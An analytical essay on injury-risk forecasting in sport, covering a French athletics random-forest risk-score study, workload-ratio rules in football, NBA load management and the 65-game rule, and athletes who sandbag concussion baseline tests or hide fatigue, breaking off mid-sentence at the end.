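The data came from questionnaires on a website. Athletes first gave their age, height, weight, main event and last season's injuries and illnesses. Every morning they rated their sleep, fatigue, pain, anxiety and motivation, and every evening they reported their training, stress, emotions and any illness or injury. An injury counted if it came from athletics and made the athlete cut back or stop. No doctor had to confirm it. The protocol gave only the research team and an engineer access to the database, so athletes had less reason to answer dishonestly than if a coach were reading their answers.

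For the first four weeks, the researchers only collected data. They then fitted a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. The model used 26 variables to estimate the probability of a new injury the next day. Athletes had access to these estimates for 34 weeks, and the researchers retrained the model every week on the data collected so far. A growing share of those data came from athletes who could already see their estimates.

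An athlete who had filled in both of the day's questionnaires could open a page showing their injury risk from 0% to 100%. Below the score, the page showed the model's AUC, labelled "Fiabilité" (reliability), and listed the variables that had raised the score (in red) or lowered it (in blue). Dandrieux, Navarro and colleagues (2023) specified in their study protocol, *Relationship between a daily injury risk estimation feedback (I-REF)*, that athletes would get no individual advice and could ignore the page.

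The page was hard to interpret. Over the 34 weeks, athletes reported 66 injuries across 8,665 evenings, so the average daily risk was below 1%. An athlete who saw a score of 20% would want to know whether one in five days with that score ended in injury, which AUC doesn't measure. The colored list could also mislead. If athletes with sore tendons train lightly and often get hurt, a model might learn to associate light training with injury and mark it in red. An athlete who took this as advice would train harder.

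Athletes seem to like the idea of a score more than they use one. At the 2022 European Athletics Championships, 54 athletes, coaches and health professionals answered a survey about injury prediction. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave average ratings of 84 for their intention to use it and 41 for the stress it might cause, though individual stress ratings ranged from 0 to 100. Only 20 of them were athletes, and they were rating a hypothetical tool. The athletes in IPredict-AI, who received real scores, opened 57% of them on average, and their average rating for how much they used those to adapt their training was 36 out of 100.

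### From 897 athletes to 112

Of the 1,010 athletes who registered, 897 met the entry criteria, 564 began the first four weeks and 174 went on to the period with scores. The analysis covers the 112 who answered at least once during that period, or one in eight of those eligible. Most of the others left before anyone had seen a score, so the scores can't be why they left. Those who stayed were probably unusually willing to keep a diary, but even they went from completing both questionnaires on 87% of days in the first four weeks to 31% of days after that.

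Forty-two of the 112 reported an injury. Together, the athletes reported 379 days with injury and 6,699 hours of training and competition.

### Use of the score and days lost to injury

The main outcome was injury burden, the number of days with injury per 1,000 hours of athletics. Each evening, athletes rated how much they had used the score to adapt their training, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("totally"). Dandrieux and colleagues averaged each athlete's ratings and estimated how injury burden varied with that average, adjusting for age, sex and injuries in the previous season. The result is a ratio, with values below 1 meaning that athletes who reported more use had a lower burden.

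| Analysis | Ratio per point of use | 95% confidence interval | Difference in burden for ten more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 112 athletes | 0.992 | 0.977 to 1.007 | 8% lower |
| The 76 who answered on at least 9% of days | 0.981 | 0.965 to 0.998 | 17% lower |
| Missing days filled in, best case | 0.919 | 0.885 to 0.954 | 57% lower |
| Missing days filled in, worst case | 1.054 | 1.041 to 1.067 | 69% higher |

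The last column raises the ratio to the tenth power, so the first row is 0.992¹⁰ = 0.923. The confidence interval for that row runs from a 21% lower burden to a 7% higher one, so the score could have been quite useful or slightly harmful.

The second row comes from repeating the analysis with every possible minimum response rate from 0% to 100%. It makes sense to leave out people who hardly ever answered, because an athlete who reports on five evenings and is hurt on one of them will have a very high injury burden. But the researchers hadn't picked the 9% cutoff, about 21 days, in advance. They had planned to analyse only athletes who answered every day, and there were none. With so many cutoffs, the chance that at least one gives a significant result by luck is higher than the usual 5%, though it is hard to say how much higher because the groups overlap. The p-value of 0.027 is therefore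 weaker evidence than it would be from a single planned test. At the same cutoff, athletes who used the score more also had fewer injuries per hour (p = 0.046), but they were no less likely to have at least one injury and did not go longer before the first.

Dandrieux and colleagues describe the second row as a 19% decrease in burden for every ten points of use, with an interval from 2% to 35%. That is ten times the 1.9% decrease for one point, but the model's ratios have to be multiplied together, which gives a 17% decrease with an interval from 2% to 30%. The difference is small over ten points, but adding the percentages over 60 points would give an impossible decrease of 114%.

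Multiplied over the whole scale, 0.981 implies that athletes who used the score "totally" had 85% less injury burden than those who did not use it at all, though the interval is very wide, from 18% to 97%. A reduction of 85% is hard to believe for a web page that gave no advice, and it seems more likely that heavy users differed from the others in some other way.

The last two rows show how much the result depends on the missing answers. The 112 athletes left 17,879 of 26,544 evening questionnaires blank, or about two thirds. The best case assumes no injuries on those days, and the worst case assumes an injury on every one. Both assume full use of the score on those days, so the athletes with the most blanks are counted as the heaviest users. The assumption about injuries therefore largely determines whether heavier use appears to be linked to fewer injuries or more.

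Neither case is realistic. The worst case adds 17,879 days with injury to the 379 that athletes reported. But a milder version is plausible, because an injured runner may see little point in filling in a training diary. Injuries would then be more common on the blank days than on the others, and the effect on the main result would depend on whether heavy users were more or less likely to stop answering when hurt.

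### Who used the score, and how

Athletes chose how much to use the score, and those who used it more may also have been more likely to warm up properly and go to bed early. That would make the score look more protective than it is. If athletes with a sore hamstring paid more attention to their scores, the score would look less protective than it is, a bias called confounding by indication. Injuries could also have affected reported use, because an injured athlete has little training to adapt and may therefore give a low rating. A holdout group whose scores stayed hidden would have addressed all of these problems, but every athlete in the study had access.

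Dandrieux and colleagues acknowledge that athletes may have reacted to their own diaries instead of the forecast. The website also had a dashboard of each athlete's fatigue, pain and sleep over time. An athlete who had just entered a high pain rating could decide on an easy session without the random forest's forecast.

The researchers also did not analyse what athletes changed. They point out that some may have trained less after a high score, while others trained harder after a low one. Both would count as use, although the first should prevent injuries and the second might cause them. If athletes did both, the effects could cancel out and produce the weak association in the main analysis.

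The study can also count an athlete as worse off when she loses fewer days to injury, because it divides those days by her hours of athletics. Suppose she would normally train for 100 hours and have 10 days with injury, which is a burden of 100 days per 1,000 hours. If her scores lead her to train for only 80 hours and she has 9 days with injury, her burden rises to 112.5.

### What an AUC of 0.63 means here

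The model's AUC varied little over the 34 weeks and averaged 0.63, which is fairly ordinary for an injury-risk model. *Machine learning applications in sport* cites a review of 11 papers on injury risk in which AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.87.

A score with an AUC of 0.63 is not much help for deciding when to rest. If scores on injury days and on other days follow bell curves of the same width, the highest-scoring tenth of days would contain about a fifth of the injuries. In this study, that would be about 14 injuries in 867 days. Athletes who rested on all of those days would rest about 60 times for every injury they could avoid.

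Even 0.63 may overstate how well the model predicts injuries. According to the protocol, the researchers would repeatedly build a model on a random 75% of the data and test it on the rest. Unless they kept each athlete's days together, the test data could include athletes who were also in the training data, and days earlier than some of the training days. Height, weight and age nearly identify an athlete, so a model could score well by recognising injury-prone athletes without being able to tell which days were riskier for them, which is what an athlete needs to know when deciding whether to train tomorrow.

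The inputs also included existing injuries and pain, which makes it easier to identify people who already have a problem. In *Predicting self‐reported injury status among runners*, a study of runners preparing for the New York City Marathon, the models did well for runners overall but poorly for those not already modifying their training, for whom a warning would be most useful.

The score may also have changed the injuries used to test it. In an invented example of 10,000 days, 2,000 have high scores. Athletes get hurt on 2% of the high-scoring days and 0.6% of the others, which makes 88 injuries and an AUC of 0.63. The overall injury rate in this example is close to the study's, and at least three different explanations could account for the figures.

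| How athletes responded | Risk without the score, high-scoring days | Risk without the score, other days | AUC without the score | Injuries without the score | Effect of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They ignored it | 2% | 0.6% | 0.63 | 88 | None |
| They eased off when it was high | 3% | 0.6% | 0.68 | 108 | 20 injuries prevented |
| They trained harder when it was low | 2% | 0.4% | 0.68 | 72 | 16 injuries caused |

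The AUC and the injury records are the same in all three stories. In the second and third, the model estimates untreated risk better than its AUC suggests, but it has helped the athletes in one and hurt them in the other.

In the actual study, the effect on AUC was probably diluted. Many athletes made little use of their scores, and the researchers kept the data from the first four weeks, when there were no scores. Those weeks provided about a quarter of the days on which the 112 athletes completed both questionnaires (2,721 of 10,995). Each new week added little to the data, so the steady weekly AUC is weak evidence that athletes did not react. Comparing days when athletes opened their score with days when they didn't would be more revealing, although they may have been more likely to look when they were worried.

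### A randomized trial of four things at once

Dandrieux and colleagues call for randomized trials, and members of the same team designed one called I-ReductAI, described in *Effect of an unsupervised multidomain intervention integrating education, exercises, psychological techniques* (Iatropoulos, Dandrieux and colleagues, 2025). Over 20 weeks from March to July 2025, half of the athletes would continue their usual training. The other half would also get 12 short educational videos, exercise programs for their event, 12 recordings of breathing and mindfulness exercises, and a daily injury forecast. Both groups would fill in the same evening questionnaire, so answering it should affect both about equally. The main outcome is the time to each injury during the last 14 weeks, which gives the program six weeks to take effect.

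The trial can't isolate the forecast's effect, because the groups differ in all four parts of the program. If the treated athletes have fewer injuries, the exercises alone might be the reason. Iatropoulos and colleagues accept this, arguing that injuries have many interacting causes and that testing each part separately would miss this complexity. They plan to record how often athletes use each part, but athletes will choose how much to use it, as they did in IPredict-AI.

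Sample size is another reason to test the parts together. The researchers assumed that the whole program would cut the injury rate by 30%. If h is the injury rate with the program divided by the rate without it, the number of injuries needed for a 90% chance of detecting the effect is roughly

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln h)².

For h = 0.7 this gives 330 injuries, the number in the protocol. To test the forecast separately, the researchers could give everyone the other three parts and show the scores to only half of the athletes. If the scores cut injuries by 10%, the researchers would need about 3,800 injuries to detect the effect.

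The evidence behind the 30% is thin. For the forecast, Iatropoulos and colleagues cite "a small but significant association" from IPredict-AI, which is the result at the 9% cutoff, not the main result. For exercise, they cite a 60% reduction after six weeks from a secondary analysis of an earlier trial. *How to Reduce the Risk of Injuries in Track and Field?* describes what appears to be the same trial. Only 8.8% of the athletes in its exercise group did the exercises twice a week as requested, and about 65% of athletes in each group got injured. I-ReductAI also leaves athletes unsupervised, so they may skip the exercises too. Missing answers could again reduce the usable data, because the main analysis stops following an athlete at the first unanswered day.

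The researchers calculated that they needed 784 athletes. A copy of the trial's registry record on the website Syfrah (2025) lists 643 athletes and a completion date of July 21, 2025. The record was last updated in April 2025 and contains no results, and none appear to have come out since.

The researchers could still use the control group as a holdout group to test the forecasts' accuracy, because its athletes fill in the same questionnaire and the researchers could calculate their scores after the season. The protocol does not list this test among its outcomes. The test would also work best with a model trained only on data from athletes who could not see their scores, but the researchers planned to start from a model trained on data from the earlier study, in which athletes could see their scores for 34 of the 38 weeks.

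## Managing training by a workload ratio in football and basketball

The athletes in the French study could use their scores as they liked, but coaches in football and other team sports often use a simpler number that comes with a rule, the acute:chronic workload ratio. This is a player's training load over the last week (the acute load) divided by their average weekly load over about four weeks (the chronic load). Under the rule, the coach plans training to keep the ratio within a fixed range.

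A common way to measure load is to multiply a session's length in minutes by the player's rating of how hard it was, from 0 to 10. An hour rated 5 counts as 300 units. Suppose a player does five such sessions a week for three weeks (1,500 units a week) and eight in the fourth week (2,400 units). The four-week average is 1,725 units a week, and the ratio is 2,400/1,725, or 1.39.

### From an observation to a rule

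The ratio is based on the idea that training prepares the body for more training, so a hard week is riskier for someone who has trained little lately. Researchers first looked for a link with injury in elite cricket fast bowlers. According to *Wearable sensors for monitoring the internal and external workload of the athlete*, bowlers with a ratio of 0.99 or less had a 4% chance of injury over the next seven days, and those with a ratio of 1.5 or more had two to four times the risk. The sports scientist Tim Gabbett proposed using the ratio to judge whether an athlete is training too much, too little or about right. Ratios from 0.8 to 1.3 became known as the "sweet spot" and ratios of 1.5 or more as the "danger zone". *Relation Between Training Load and Recovery-Stress State in High-Performance Swimming* applies these terms to swimmers.

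The bowlers' figures show who got hurt, but a coach who cuts a player's training to lower the ratio assumes that the high ratio put the player at risk. That assumption may be wrong. For example, a player coming back from injury has trained little for weeks, so the first normal week produces a high ratio, and the old injury may make a new one more likely whatever the ratio is.

Suarez-Arrones, De Alba and colleagues (2020) found such peaks in *Player Monitoring in Professional Soccer*, which followed 15 reserve players at a Spanish club for ten weeks. Two players, one returning from a knee operation and the other from a groin injury, had unusually high ratios, but neither got hurt again. All 13 players who stayed healthy exceeded 1.5 at least once on some measure of running. Only two players got hurt, one of them with a concussion, so the study provides little evidence about the causes of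 injury. It does show how often a club would get warnings about players who then stayed healthy.

### The same week in both halves

The last week's load counts in the top half of the ratio and again in the average below it. Even if a player's weekly loads were random, this overlap would give the acute and chronic loads a correlation of 0.5. It also hides part of any change. If u is the last week's load divided by the average of the three weeks before, the usual ratio is

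r = 4u/(u + 3).

| Last week compared with the three weeks before (u) | Usual ratio (r) |
|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 0.80 |
| The same | 1.00 |
| 1.5 times | 1.33 |
| 1.8 times | 1.50 |
| 2 times | 1.60 |
| 5 times | 2.50 |

However hard the player trains, r can never exceed 4.

The ratio's defenders rightly answer that r rises whenever u does, so both versions put players in the same order and have the same AUC. Only the cut-off has to change, from 1.5 to 1.8. In practice, people don't always change it. *Wearable Devices and Digital Biomarkers for Optimizing Training Tolerances and Athlete Performance*, a case study of a college soccer team, gives the attacking midfielders' ratio in one week as 1.43 with the overlap and 1.68 without it, so a cut-off of 1.5 would flag them only without the overlap. *Data-Driven External-Load Analytics*, on elite handball, leaves the current week out of the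 average and flags ratios of 1.30 or more. With the overlap, that cut-off would be roughly 1.2, inside the original sweet spot.

Removing the overlap doesn't show that dividing by the chronic load is useful. Impellizzeri, Woodcock and colleagues (2020) tested this in *What Role Do Chronic Workloads Play in the Acute to Chronic Workload Ratio?* by replacing players' real chronic loads with fixed or random numbers. They concluded that the real loads gave no predictive advantage and that the ratio merely rescales the last week's load.

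Rescaling a player's workload can make a weak link with injury look strong. Suppose the odds of injury rise by 10% for every 150 units of load in the last week. Dividing everybody's load by 1,500 leaves each player's risk unchanged, but one new unit equals 1,500 old ones, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, per new unit. Impellizzeri and colleagues found that reducing the spread of the numbers in this way, and sorting them into categories without good reason, inflated the apparent effect of the last week's load. They recommend dropping the ratio.

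The last week's load may still matter, and a rule based on the ratio may happen to limit it. Testing this requires an experiment.

### The Norwegian trial

*Does load management using the acute:chronic workload ratio prevent health problems?* (Dalen-Lorentsen, Bjørneboe and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomized trial of the rule. The trial enrolled 482 elite footballers in Norwegian under-19 teams and assigned 18 teams to use the ratio for the 2018 season and 16 to train as usual.

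Coaches in the ratio group got a one-hour introduction and planning software. Every Sunday evening, they planned the next week for each player. The software combined the planned load with the player's load over the previous 21 days. It suggested more training if the ratio would be below 0.8 and less if it would be above 1.5. Coaches were also supposed to adjust the plan during the week if a player did much more or less than planned.

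This range is wide. By the formula above, a coach could plan a week's load of between a quarter and three fifths of the previous three weeks' total. For a player used to 1,500 units a week, the limits are 1,125 and 2,700 units, so an ordinary week would not break the rule.

Once a month, players reported any injury or illness from the past seven days. The researchers called a problem substantial if it at least moderately reduced the player's training or performance, or stopped the player from taking part.

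| Outcome | Ratio teams | Other teams | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any health problem | 65.7% | 63.8% | 1.8 points higher (4.1 lower to 7.7 higher) |
| Substantial health problem | 31.1% | 35.3% | 4.1 points lower (9.9 lower to 1.6 higher) |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 40% reduction in health problems, or about 25 points, and the first row rules out a reduction that large. The second row is compatible with a useful effect, since a fall of 9.9 points would remove more than a quarter of the substantial problems.

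One explanation is that the ratio does not cause injury, so changing it does not prevent injuries. This fits what Impellizzeri and colleagues found. It also fits two studies of young players in *The Association Between Training Load and Injury Risk in Elite Youth Soccer*, neither of which found a significant link between the ratio and injury.

Dalen-Lorentsen and colleagues put more weight on the rule's uniformity. The software used each player's own training history but applied the same limits to everyone, whatever their age or past injuries. In *Does load management using the Acute:Chronic Workload Ratio prevent health problems?*, a Klokavskade web page about the trial, the group advises coaches to keep managing load, because the main purpose of doing so has always been to improve performance. Individual limits might work better, but the trial did not test them, and a coach could defend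 almost any failed rule by saying it needed to be more individual.

Coaches may also not have followed the rule closely enough. After the season, the researchers asked the 11 coaches who had stayed in the ratio group whether they had used the software every week. Five of the eight who answered (63%) said yes. If the three who didn't answer had not used it every week, the figure is 45%. If the rule helped only in teams that used it every week, the trial's limit of 4.1 points for the whole group would allow a fall of about 6.5 points in those teams at 63% compliance, or 9 points at 45%. The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit because of poor compliance. To miss the 40% reduction that the researchers had hoped for, compliance would have to have been as low as about 16%.

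These calculations rely on what coaches reported, and opening the software doesn't mean a coach changed a plan. The researchers acknowledge that they had no log of how often coaches did so. The comparison teams didn't record their training load, so nobody knows whether the two groups' ratios differed. The range was so wide that many coaches in the comparison group may have stayed within it without trying.

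The software could also give bad advice when players forgot to report a session, because it counted that session as no training. If a player who trained 1,500 units a week reported only half of the previous three weeks' sessions, a normal, fully reported week would appear as a ratio of 1.6, and the software would suggest reducing it. Players sent in 15,253 reports for 25,004 planned sessions, or 61%, although the paper gives the response rate as 74%.

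Dropouts also weaken the comparison. Nine teams withdrew shortly after learning their group, seven of them in the ratio group, including four that wanted to be in the other group. The final analysis covers 394 players. The outcome was also broader than the one the rule was meant to change, because it included colds and other illnesses. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Training load management to reduce injuries in elite youth football* (2018), listed injuries that cost players time as the secondary outcome, but the published paper used substantial health problems instead.

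The trial is good evidence that giving every coach this software and this range would not produce a large benefit. The result could mean either that the rule doesn't work or that it hardly changed what coaches did.

### What the observational studies add

Six years later, pooled studies still show a link between the ratio and injury. Ding, Weldon and colleagues (2026), in *Acute:chronic workload ratio and load management for team sports*, found 41 studies that met their criteria and could combine the results of 16, with 797 athletes. Randomized trials were eligible, but all 41 were observational cohort studies, in which researchers recorded load and injuries without assigning anyone to a training rule. The Norwegian trial is therefore not among them, and its result doesn't contradict the pooled one, because the ratio can be linked to injury even if managing it prevents none.

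The pooled effect was 0.35 on a standardized scale (Hedges' g), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.54. Under the usual conversion, this corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.9. If the risk in a normal week were 4%, as among the cricketers, it would be about 7% in a week with a high ratio, so about 93 of every 100 players flagged would not get hurt. This is only an illustration, because Ding and colleagues warn that the studies have no common baseline risk. The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain.

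The effect was nearly the same for non-contact injuries, such as a pulled muscle (0.55), and contact injuries, such as those from a tackle (0.54), which is hard to reconcile with the theory. Tired muscles might explain some collisions, but it would be surprising if they explained as many collisions as muscle strains. A simpler possibility is that weeks with a high ratio often include more match play, which exposes players to both kinds of injury. For injuries that made players miss time, which clubs care about most, the effect was 0.01, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.37.

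Ding and colleagues also discuss reverse causation, in which an injury can change the ratio that is supposed to predict it. For example, a player with a sore hamstring may train less for several days before a doctor diagnoses an injury. Some researchers left out the last three days of load before an injury and others left out the last seven, but neither choice is sure to remove the problem.

Shane Malone, who led an early study linking the ratio to injury in professional soccer, co-wrote the paper, which defends a much smaller role for the ratio than the original rule gave it. The paper recommends that staff respond to an unusual value by checking the player's symptoms, recovery and schedule, and never use the ratio alone to decide whether the player trains. This advice is reasonable, but it makes the ratio harder to test because the result now depends on what each member of staff does after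 checking.

### Resting players in the NBA

Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) often respond to signs of fatigue by resting healthy players, a practice known as load management. CBS Sports' *What the NBA's load-management report didn't say about rest and injuries* describes how the Golden State Warriors tracked fatigue in 2015 with wearable devices, arena cameras and daily questionnaires. After six games in nine days, the team rested four of its best players based on the data, so nobody can know whether any of them would have been hurt if they had played.

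In January 2024, the NBA sent teams a 57-page report on load management by the health-data company IQVIA. According to Sports Illustrated's *New NBA Study Reveals No Correlation Between Load Management and Injury Prevention* (2024), the report covered 150 players a season from 2014 to 2023. Players who missed games for rest were no less likely to get hurt later in the season or in the playoffs, even after the analysts accounted for age, injury history and minutes played. Injuries also didn't rise when games were close together. *Improving Practice and Performance in Basketball* cites an earlier comparison in which players who rested for about six games had no fewer playoff injuries than those who rested for about one.

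Both comparisons are open to confounding by indication, because teams rest players they think are at higher risk. If a night off lowers a tired player's risk to that of a fresh teammate, comparing the two will show no benefit.

Accounting for age, injury history and minutes solves this only if those facts show which players are tired. Action News Jax reports that the league could not get practice data from every team and had no information on sleep or mental stress. The Warriors' staff chose whom to rest partly from data of this kind, so the league's analysts lacked some of the information behind the decisions they were studying. The result for crowded schedules has a similar weakness, since the players most likely to get injured may have been resting.

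The report's focus on later injuries also leaves out the most direct benefit of rest, which is that a player can't get hurt in a game he doesn't play. Injuries are around ten times as frequent in professional competition as in training, according to *The Relationship between Training Load and Injury Risk in Basketball*.

Injury records are another source of error. In 2016, the Memphis Grizzlies released Mario Chalmers the day after he tore his Achilles tendon, which meant he would be counted as missing no games through injury. David Weiss, the NBA's senior vice president of player matters, said of the report, "To be clear, we also lack evidence that load management fails to reduce injuries."

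### The 65-game rule

By then, the league had already begun to discourage rest. Since the 2023–24 season, a player has generally had to play at least 20 minutes in 65 of the 82 regular-season games to qualify for awards such as Most Valuable Player or All-NBA selection. A separate participation policy restricts when teams can rest their stars. The awards also affect pay. Dunking with Wolves' *Anthony Edwards isn't yet eligible for a supermax extension in 2027* (2026) explains that Edwards, a Minnesota Timberwolves guard, narrowly missed the 65-game minimum and so didn't automatically qualify for the largest type of contract.

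The rule changes what a player wants from an injury forecast. Without it, a warning is useful whenever missing a game would do him less harm than the risk of playing. The rule allows him only 17 absences, and games missed through real injuries count toward that limit. Suppose a team rests a star whenever his risk of injury in a game reaches 5%. Sitting out 17 games at exactly that risk would prevent an average of 0.85 injuries, so he could use all his absences on rest without preventing any.

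How much an absence matters to a player also depends on how many he has left. In November, he may accept a day off because of a moderate score. If he has none left in March, resting because of the same score would mean giving up an award and perhaps a much larger contract, so he has a reason to argue with the score or to hide the soreness that produced it. Once he has missed an eighteenth game, he can no longer win the award and loses that reason to avoid rest. His team, however, wants him healthy for the playoffs and might save money if he fails to qualify for the larger contract, so he has some reason to distrust a high score from team staff.

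Giannis Antetokounmpo of the Milwaukee Bucks was in this position in March 2024. Action News Jax reports that he had played 59 games, and needed six more to stay eligible for MVP, when he missed a game with a sore Achilles tendon. He then missed only two games with a hamstring problem in the same leg. In April he strained his calf without contact and was out for the start of the playoffs. The timing is consistent with the worry about the rule, but outsiders cannot tell how much the rule influenced him.

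Joel Embiid's knee injury that January is weaker evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NBA commissioner Adam Silver isn’t willing to give up on the new* (2024) describes speculation that the rule influenced Embiid's decision to play, but he left the game after an opponent landed on his knee, which could also happen to a rested player.

The rule seems to have changed behavior. Stars played about 85% of their games in its first season, up from about 75% over the previous three, though the participation policy began at the same time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Silver as saying that the rule had generally worked and that people talked much less about load management. However, the increase in games played doesn't show that injuries fell. *Short-Term Workload Patterns Before Achilles Tendon Rupture in National Basketball Association Players* (Kumar, Sang and colleagues, 2026) reports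 that a record seven players ruptured an Achilles tendon in 2024–25. That is too few to blame on the rule, particularly without knowing how many would have done so under the old one.

The change in behavior will also make the league's study harder to repeat. If players now skip games only when they feel really bad, those who rest will be at higher risk of injury than those who rested before 2023. Their injury rate afterwards could go up even if rest works as well as it used to, and an analyst comparing the two periods might conclude that rest had stopped working.

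The players' union agreed to the 65-game rule in collective bargaining but now wants the league to abolish it or add an exception for significant injuries, the Associated Press reported after Detroit's Cade Cunningham got hurt in March 2026. Cunningham and Anthony Edwards missed out on that season's awards because of the rule (Front Office Sports, *Cunningham, Edwards Out of NBA Season Awards Due to 65-Game Rule*, 2026). By late November, *Anthony Edwards, Ja Morant, Kawhi Leonard among nine NBA stars in danger* (Amico, 2026) listed nine stars at risk of losing award eligibility in the new season.

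Silver's latest suggestion, shorter games, would reduce the load without anyone having to forecast who needs rest. *Pour Adam Silver, la saison NBA de 82 matchs reste la ligne rouge* (Hay-Lemétais, 2026) reports that Silver is open to cutting games from 48 minutes to 40 but not, for now, to a season of fewer than 82 games. The shorter games would remove as much playing time as dropping about 14 games. Unless the league also changed the award rule, stars would still have to appear in 65 games, and the 20-minute minimum would rise from five twelfths of a game to half.

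## Athletes who underperform on baseline tests or hide fatigue

A basketball player who needs one more game to qualify for an award has a reason to play down a sore hamstring. Athletes in many sports have similar reasons to look fit. Some deliberately do badly on a preseason concussion test so that their results after a head injury will look normal by comparison.

### Baseline concussion tests

In baseline testing, an athlete takes a test of memory, attention and reaction time before the season and again after a blow to the head. Medical staff compare the two scores when deciding whether the athlete can safely play. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder as a Mediating Variable for Invalid Baseline Profiles* describes ImPACT, a computerized test, as the most widely used in sport. According to *The preparticipation evaluation of the young athlete*, the US Centers for Disease Control and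 Prevention and the American Academy of Neurology recommend baseline testing.

Comparing scores from before and after a concussion gives athletes a reason to do badly on the first test on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Suppose a team holds out anyone whose score drops by 10 points or more. A player who makes an honest effort in preseason and scores 90, then scores 76 after a concussion, has dropped 14 points and is held out. If the player had deliberately scored 84 in preseason, the drop would be only 8 and the player would pass. Staff would also ask about symptoms, but the player can hide those.

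ImPACT has validity indicators, which flag scores that suggest the person wasn't really trying. Kristi Erdal, a neuropsychologist at Colorado College, asked 75 of the college's athletes to do badly on the test. She chose athletes who had finished their sports careers there so that the study would not teach current players to cheat. Colorado College (2012) reports that eight of the 75 (11%) lowered their scores without being flagged, by doing only somewhat badly on parts of the test.

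Later experiments found that more fakers went undetected. *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT, Without Detection, Is More Difficult* (Schatz and Glatts, 2013) compared people who did their best with two groups of fakers, one of them coached. Oddly, ImPACT flagged more of the coached fakers than the uncoached ones. But all the percentages reported for the fakers are multiples of five, which suggests 20 people in each group, and if so the difference is only three people. *Half of Purposeful Baseline Sandbaggers Undetected by ImPACT's Embedded Invalidity Indicators* (Raab, Peak and Knoderer, 2019) randomly assigned 37 people to take the test normally and 40 to underperform. ImPACT flagged nobody in the first group and half of the second.

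| People told to underperform | Share whom ImPACT did not flag |
|---|---|
| Athletes at Colorado College | 89% failed, 11% got through |
| Uncoached group, Schatz and Glatts | 40% |
| Coached group, Schatz and Glatts | 25% |
| Underperforming group, Raab and colleagues | 50% |

Part of the gap may come from differences in who was counted. Erdal's eight athletes both lowered their scores and avoided a flag, whereas the other rows may include people who avoided a flag because they hardly lowered their scores. The volunteers also had nothing at stake, while a real player has a season to protect and can ask teammates what worked for them.

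These experiments show only how many people can sandbag. An online survey asked 74 former athletes at a Florida university about their actual baseline tests. One in five said they had not given their best effort, and 7% admitted sandbagging, most often because they feared losing playing time. That 7% is about five people, so even if the 74 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 15%. Nearly a third (31%) had heard a teammate admit to sandbagging, but several may have heard the same teammate.

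A flag is also weak evidence that any one athlete sandbagged. *Influence of Special Education, ADHD, Autism, and Learning Disorders on ImPACT Validity* covers 33,772 high school athletes, 7.1% of whom had invalid baselines by the standard criteria. At that rate, ImPACT would flag 71 of every 1,000 athletes. If 7% of athletes sandbag and ImPACT catches half of them, 35 of those flagged would be sandbaggers and 36 would not, while another 35 sandbaggers would go unflagged. This is only a rough illustration, because the 7% sandbagging rate comes from college athletes and the 7.1% invalid rate from high school athletes.

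Stricter checks catch more fakers, but they also flag more honest athletes. With extra indicators, Schatz and Glatts identified 95% of the uncoached fakers and all of the coached ones. But when other researchers applied three "red flags" to the baselines of 6,346 high school athletes, they classed 47% as sandbagging, which is hard to believe. Honest athletes with ADHD, autism or a learning disorder are particularly likely to be flagged. In the study of 33,772 athletes, between 9.7% and 54.3% of those with such a disorder or a history of special education had invalid baselines, depending on the criteria. A team can limit the harm by treating a flag as a reason to repeat the test, which takes little effort, rather than as proof of cheating.

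Another option is to skip the baseline and compare the athlete's score after the injury with what is normal for similar people, which would remove the benefit of sandbagging. *The utility of post concussion neuropsychological data* (2012) found that scores after the injury alone identified most of the college athletes whose performance had reliably declined, though it describes the finding as preliminary. However, an athlete who normally scores far above average can decline a lot and still look normal.

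None of this helps if the athlete never mentions the blow to the head. Baugh (2019) surveyed college football players and found them much less likely to report a concussion to a medical professional than to report another injury (47% against 80%). Players who had had more concussions and injuries were less likely to report them.

### Honesty in daily questionnaires

Athletes report their sleep, soreness and fatigue on wellness questionnaires every day or every few days, which gives them many more chances to mislead than baseline tests do. For *Monitoring athletes through self-report*, Saw, Main and Gastin (2015) interviewed eight athletes, seven coaches and 15 support staff at a national sporting institute. Half of the athletes admitted they had sometimes withheld the truth because they did not want to seem unprofessional or unmotivated.

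The institute's staff had made this worse by punishing athletes who did not fill in the questionnaire with extra training, exclusion from training or public shaming. Some athletes then filled it in carelessly to avoid punishment. One said they always recorded the same answer, however they felt that day.

Athletes also held back because they were unsure who would read their answers. When Saw and colleagues asked them who would, some said they didn't know, and others guessed or named only a few of the staff who had access.

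Selection was the main worry for players in Gaelic games, the Irish national sports, which are amateur even at the top level. Duignan, Slevin and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Use of Mobile Athlete Self-report Measures in Elite Gaelic Games*, interviewed ten players and 11 coaches and support staff. Several players described hiding soreness or poor sleep before matches. In one team, staff noticed that a player's scores were rising faster in match week than his training could explain. He had thought he might not be picked unless his scores improved. Interviewees said a few players exaggerated fatigue to get out of training, but they mentioned players trying to look better far more often than trying to look worse.

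Some players skipped the questionnaire on bad days because recording that they were tired before a game made it harder to feel ready. Answers may therefore be missing for some of their worst days, as with the blank evenings in the French athletics study.

In *A Qualitative Study of 11 World-Class Team-Sport Athletes' Experiences Answering Subjective Questionnaires*, McCall, Wolfberg and colleagues (2023) found that athletes worried about how clubs might use their answers in contract talks and team selection. One athlete trusted the national coach with honest answers but would ask whether the coach was passing them to a particular person at the club. Others said they answered honestly when staff changed their training in response, and put down anything when nothing changed.

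So acting on athletes' answers can make them more or less honest, depending on the action. A tired player has more reason to tell the truth if the coach responds with a lighter session than if the coach benches them.

These three studies interviewed 29 athletes in total and didn't check their answers against anything else. Athletes who mislead their own staff may not be frank with a researcher either. The interviews are good evidence of why athletes hide fatigue, but they can't show what proportion of answers are false.

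### When hiding fatigue pays

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this kind of behavior as a game with two moves. First, an organisation publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people on the basis of some input. Then each person, knowing the rule, can change the input at a cost. A person whose true input is x submits the input y that maximizes

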